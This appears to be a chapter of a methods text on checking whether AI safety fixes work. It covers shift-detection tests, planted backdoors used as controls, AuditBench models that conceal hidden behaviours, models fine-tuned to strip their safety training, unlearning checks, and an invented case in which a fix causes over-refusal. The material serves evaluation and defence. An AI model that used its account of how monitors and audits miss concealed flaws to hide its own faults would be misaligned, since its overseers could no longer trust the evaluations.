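Sometimes the evaluator knows which behaviour to watch but not how it might change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution. The test can detect a change in the spread of the scores even if the average stays the same.

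Their test works like a series of bets. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring tool rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Write b for the original model's score and b′ for the changed model's. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the two will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

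Here ε is the amount of change that the evaluator will tolerate. If the true change is no larger than ε, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. With ε = 0 and a gain of 20% on every prompt, that would take 17 prompts. Real gains are smaller and less regular, so the test typically needs hundreds.

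The evaluator can check the result after every batch and stop at the first alarm. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would cause more false alarms.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each along the way. For a Llama 3 model, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

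The tolerance ε resembles an equivalence margin, but the test can show only that the change is larger than ε, not that it is smaller. The test also needs a score chosen in advance, so a toxicity test could miss an edited model that invents links between film stars and Albania without using toxic language.

### Rare failures and harmless differences

Methods that compare typical replies are poor at finding rare failures. If a fix makes a model give dangerous advice in one reply out of 1,000, 20 randomly chosen replies have about a 2% chance of including an example. Even at 3.4%, the frequency of the harmful financial advice, the chance is only about 50%.

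A rare behaviour is also hard to confirm. Suppose it appears in a share f of the fixed model's replies and never in the original's, and the judge always recognises it but scores all other replies at random. The AUC is then 0.5 + f/2. Pope and colleagues calculate that with 400 replies, a description needs an AUC of about 0.60 to be the only one of 135 confirmed, so the behaviour would have to appear in about 20% of replies. Grouping prompts by topic helps if the failures are concentrated in one group. An adaptive search can find much rarer failures because it focuses on areas where it has already found some, but for the same reason it can't estimate how often they occur.

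A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily damage. The model trained on another model's reasoning had by far the most accepted Persona descriptions, but many of them described improvements. It stayed on topic more often and rejected harm and deception more consistently.

An evaluator therefore has to decide whether each difference is intended, harmless or harmful, and then measure the harmful ones with a test designed for them. For the edited Llama model, the evaluator could collect new questions about entertainers, count the invented political claims before and after the edits, and compare the increase with a margin set in advance.

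## Checking the evaluation itself with planted faults and healthy models

A report of no damage is convincing only if the evaluation would have detected damage. An evaluator can check this by running the evaluation on controls, which are models for which the right result is already known. The evaluation should report damage in a positive control, which is known to be damaged, but not in a negative control, which is known to be healthy.

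| Control | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | Gives a model a known flaw, then applies the fix | Whether the fix removes the flaw |
| Healthy model | Applies the fix to a model without the flaw | Losses that come from the fix alone |
| Known damage | Degrades a model by measured steps | The smallest loss that the tests detect |
| Known success | Tests a model that never had the flaw as if it were a fixed one | Whether the tests would pass a perfect fix |

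*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which discusses false positives in science, adds that a negative control must go through the whole analysis, including any selection. If a developer makes ten versions of a fix and reports the best, the control must also be the best of ten versions.

### Planted faults

Natural flaws make poor test cases because researchers often don't know the ground truth and can't control other differences between models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this reason for using planted flaws instead. One of its models trains only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. The test is whether it also confirms incorrect answers after training.

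Backdoors are especially convenient for testing a repair method, because whoever plants one knows the trigger and the target class. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers to test LoRAcle, a repair method that isn't given the trigger. For each class, LoRAcle trains a small add-on that pushes the model towards that class, and measures how far this shifts the model's weights. A backdoor is already a shortcut to its target class, so that class should need an unusually small shift in a direction the weights already favour. LoRAcle measures this in two ways and repairs a single class if both measures identify the same one, or several classes if they don't. To make the repair, it reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the add-on to give the right answer when the trigger is present.

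Arazzi and Nocera varied the strength of the backdoor by changing how many training images contained the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the result depended heavily on this choice:

| Training images with the trigger | Models in which LoRAcle treated the true target class |
|---|---|
| 1% | 42% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% |

Planting only strong backdoors would have made the method appear to find the target class almost always. The type of backdoor also mattered. Every tested method for identifying the target class failed on Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of the altered training images correct.

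Planted faults are better at showing that a fix can fail than at showing that it will work on a natural flaw. A planted flaw often comes from brief training on narrow data and has known boundaries, while a natural one may have many causes and appear in situations nobody has thought of. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours, warns that models which readily disclose a flaw are poor stand-ins for models that conceal one. An evaluator should plant faint and concealed versions of a fault as well as obvious ones like the personas that Pope and colleagues used.

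### Healthy models

A healthy model has no fault to remove, so any real loss after a fix is collateral damage. Arazzi and Nocera ran LoRAcle on 48 clean classifiers, three for each combination of four datasets and four network designs. LoRAcle wrongly acted on 12 of them. Ten of these false alarms were among the 24 classifiers with ten classes, and two were among the 24 with 43 or 100 classes.

The 12 classifiers lost 2.7 points of accuracy on average and 4.7 at most. LoRAcle did not change the other 36, so the average loss across all 48 was about 0.7 points. The method rejects any version that loses more than 5 points, so the maximum loss could not have exceeded that limit. Overall accuracy can also hide much larger losses in single classes.

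Two other thorough repair methods, NAD and I-BAU, lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-10 classifiers by 20 to 31 points on average, and one classifier fell below 10%. The comparison is uneven because LoRAcle could leave a model unchanged, whereas the other methods had to repair every model, apparently without a 5-point limit. A fairer test would give all three methods the same detector and limit. The settings also matter, since I-BAU slightly raised overall accuracy in one of Song and colleagues' tests.

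A healthy-model test needs to be paired with a planted-fault test, because a fix that does nothing would pass the healthy-model test. Two pruning methods left the clean classifiers intact, but about 32% of attacks on backdoored classifiers still succeeded after the repair, compared with 20% for LoRAcle, 13% for NAD and 8% for I-BAU.

The same control works for language models. A developer could give refusal training to a model that already refuses appropriately, or use an editing method to insert a fact the model already knows. The fix may do more or less damage to a healthy model than to the faulty one. It has less to correct in a healthy model, but a method that searches for a fault may remove something useful instead.

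### Known damage

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tests how small a change an outside monitor can detect in a language model that a company serves online. Its benchmark, TinyChange, makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing between 1/1,024 and all of its weights, or adding random noise of increasing strength. The benchmark used five models, for a total of 290 variants.

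Each detection method compared every original model with itself 1,000 times and with each variant 1,000 times. The self-comparisons show how large a difference chance alone produces. The table gives each method's overall AUC and the smallest loss of weights it detected reliably, meaning with an AUC of at least 0.9.

| Method | What it compares | Smallest share of weights removed | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
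| MET | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 1/16 | 0.88 |
| Logprob tracking | Probabilities of the first token after the prompt "x" | 1/1,024 or less | 0.92 |

A model could lose 1/32 of its weights without the algebra test showing any change. Logprob tracking, the most sensitive method, can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it isn't the best method for judging a safety fix because it would flag almost any fix, harmful or not.

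To test an evaluation of collateral damage, an evaluator should grade the altered models by how much ability they have lost, measured on a separate, much larger set of questions. The number of training steps is a poor substitute because the size of a step can depend heavily on the training method. In one model, a step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as a step of LoRA.

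Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 online model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. An evaluator who tests a model through such a service should check that the "before" model is still the same when the "after" tests begin.

### Known success

A good evaluation also has to pass a fix that worked. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* with models retrained without a particular example, so any failure to detect the deletion is an error in the test.

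Their clearest experiment uses training data containing all 256 pairs of 16 colours and 16 shapes. A small network learns how likely each pair is. The researchers retrained it without each pair in turn and drew samples of 1,020 pairs from each retrained network. They then used six scoring rules to test whether a given pair had been deleted. A rule covers a pair if it detects the deletion at least 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when any other pair is missing.

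Four rules counted colours and shapes separately and covered none of the 256 pairs. The two rules that counted pairs covered all of them, using the same samples. If the red circle is missing, a sample should contain about 60 red items instead of 64, but random variation can easily hide that drop because the count has a standard deviation of about 8. The number of red circles should fall from 4 to 0, which is easier to detect because a pair that is still in the data has only a 1.8% chance of never appearing.

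A similar problem occurred with real images, where a membership inference attack missed many true deletions across two photograph datasets and 502 retrained models. In one analysis, researchers could detect 7.8% of the deletions only when they examined more of the network's internal signals.

Luo and colleagues also show why a known success needs a negative control. When they used a pair-counting rule to judge gradient ascent in the 256-pair task, the rule detected every requested deletion, so the method would have looked perfect on detection rate alone. But gradient ascent had distorted the other probabilities so badly that the rule also reported a deletion every time for at least one pair that had been kept.

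A test can also accept a partial deletion as complete. Suppose a developer has to delete records 1 and 2. A test that responds only to record 1 can distinguish this from the deletion of records 3 and 4, but it will also accept a model that has forgotten 1 and 3. Luo and colleagues calculated the best possible linear score for each of the 120 possible pairs from 16 records. They required every wrong deletion to get at most 25% of the score for the right one. All 120 pairs met this limit when the wrong deletions shared no record with the request, but none did when they included half-completed deletions.

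*OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests unlearning measures on 30 language models trained with the knowledge to be forgotten and 30 trained without it. A measure is faithful if it separates the two groups, and robust if its result still holds after a model is compressed or trained further. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compares 20 measures in this way, using the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, and tests robustness on 150 unlearned models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that also process images. A faithful measure may still miss an incomplete fix, because partly removed knowledge is harder to detect than the difference between models trained with all of it and models trained with none.

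### Conditions to check before reading the results

Controls can't make an experiment valid if its scorer is broken or its training code is faulty. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) therefore check three conditions before interpreting any unlearning score. They write M for the original model, M* for a reference model trained only on the data to be kept, FA for accuracy on the forget set and RA for accuracy on the retain set.

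1. **The model learned the material.** They require FA(M) − FA(M*) ≥ 0.15 and |RA(M) − RA(M*)| ≤ 0.03. No question in the forget set may have a duplicate in the retain set.
2. **The scorer can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.** As a placebo test, they score the same replies against a deliberately wrong answer.
3. **The training code does what it should.** They put known bugs back into the code to see how the results change.

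All three conditions can fail without any obvious sign. MMBench, a set of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because each appears with its options in several orders. A random split therefore put duplicates of about half the forget questions in the retain set. A lenient scoring rule accepted any reply that contained the right letter. When the prompt didn't list the options, a model scored 87% under this rule with the correct letters as the answer key and 84% with wrong letters as the key.

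With the correct code, training raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points more than on unseen questions. Training for only one pass through the data reduced this gap to 2 points, and calculating the error over the whole prompt instead of just the answer eliminated it. Both faulty runs finished normally, so an evaluator might have credited an unlearning method with removing knowledge the model never had.

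Khan and colleagues applied their threshold of 0.15 strictly, excluding two combinations of model and benchmark with gaps of 0.14 and 0.127. They admit that the threshold is a design choice, but with 100 forget questions it is about three standard errors.

They then evaluated 234 unlearned models, with the original model as a do-nothing baseline. Of the 170 that kept a retain accuracy of at least 70%, 132 were closer to the reference than the original model was in their forget and retain scores, but 159 were farther from it in their internal activations. The scores also missed some remaining knowledge. A separate experiment with science questions changed the order of the answer options. Unlearned models answered 25% of the questions they had seemingly forgotten correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the reference.

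These results come from related models, multiple-choice questions and one reference model per setting. Passing the three conditions makes a score interpretable, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

### Validating a safety score without labels

Sometimes an evaluator has no labelled answers at all. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between two chatbots, although no suitable safety benchmark exists in Norwegian. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three language models. The auditor plays a user in a set of risky scenarios, the target replies, and the judge rates each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. With N scenarios and ratings sᵢ, the score is

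score = 100 × Σ sᵢ / 4N

SimpleAudit reports the share of critical failures separately. Gautam and colleagues can't compare the scores with right answers, so they check three other things:

- **Does the score respond to a known difference in safety?** They compared ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With reliable auditors and judges, the AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00.
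- **Does the score depend mainly on the target?** They varied all three models. The target explained 52% of the variance left after accounting for the other two, compared with 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge.
- **Is the score stable?** For ordinary models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9.

The last result is weaker than it seems. The average of nine of the ten runs will always be close to the average of all ten, and 8.3 divided by 9 is already 0.9. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a ten-run average is more than 3 points. This check used only eight scenarios. The Norwegian comparison used 36, and the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points for two of the models, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points.

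The results also depend on the auditor and judge. The smallest judge rated 44% of severe failures as minor or harmless. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* describes a "Goldilocks problem" in which an auditor that is too weak exposes few problems and one that is too strong makes every target fail.

The Norwegian model Borealis scored 6 to 14 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 at the three larger sizes, but it had more critical failures on language scenarios at two of them. The best Borealis model scored only 43.7 out of 100, so it still wasn't safe, even though it was safer than Gemma 3.

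An evaluator could use the same method to compare a model before and after a fix. However, removing refusals entirely is a large change, and the check doesn't show whether the score would detect a small one or penalise over-refusal. Gautam and colleagues say that passing their checks shows only that the score responds to the target's behaviour, not that it measures safety in real use.

### An illustration: four controls for one fix

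The following case and its results are invented. A chatbot sometimes tells people who have missed a dose of medicine to take a double dose. Its developer fine-tunes it on corrected replies. Before seeing any results, the evaluator chooses a test for the double-dose advice, 500 general questions about medicines, and 300 harmless questions that mention overdoses. The largest acceptable loss on the general questions is 2 points.

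The evaluator then copies an earlier checkpoint without the fault and trains one copy, the healthy one, on ordinary medical replies. The faulty copies are trained on the same replies plus bad advice about missed doses, with many bad examples in one copy and few in another.

| Control | Right result | Invented result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known success: test the healthy copy as if it were a fixed model | No bad advice | 6% of replies marked as bad, because the judge misreads "never take a double dose" | Correct the judge and test again |
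| Known damage: test 20 copies with no loss, 20 with a 2-point loss and 20 with a 5-point loss | Few alarms in the first group, many in the others | 1, 8 and 19 alarms | Use about 1,550 general questions instead of 500 |
| Planted fault: apply the fix to the faulty copies | No bad advice | 0% after many bad examples, 12% after few | Add more varied corrections |
| Healthy model: apply the fix to the healthy copy | No loss | Refusals of harmless questions rise from 3% to 11% | Add harmless questions with helpful answers |

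The second row assumes 10% churn. At that rate, a test for harm at the 5% level detects a 2-point loss only about 40% of the time with 500 questions, compared with about 80% of the time with 1,550.

Suppose the real chatbot's refusals of harmless questions also rise, from 4% to 12%. The rise in the healthy copy, which had no bad advice to remove, suggests that the corrected replies are the cause. The developer changes the training examples to make a new version of the fix. The evaluator then repeats the planted-fault and healthy-model controls, because the new version may cause different damage. The other two controls don't involve the fix, so the evaluator repeats them only if the tests change.
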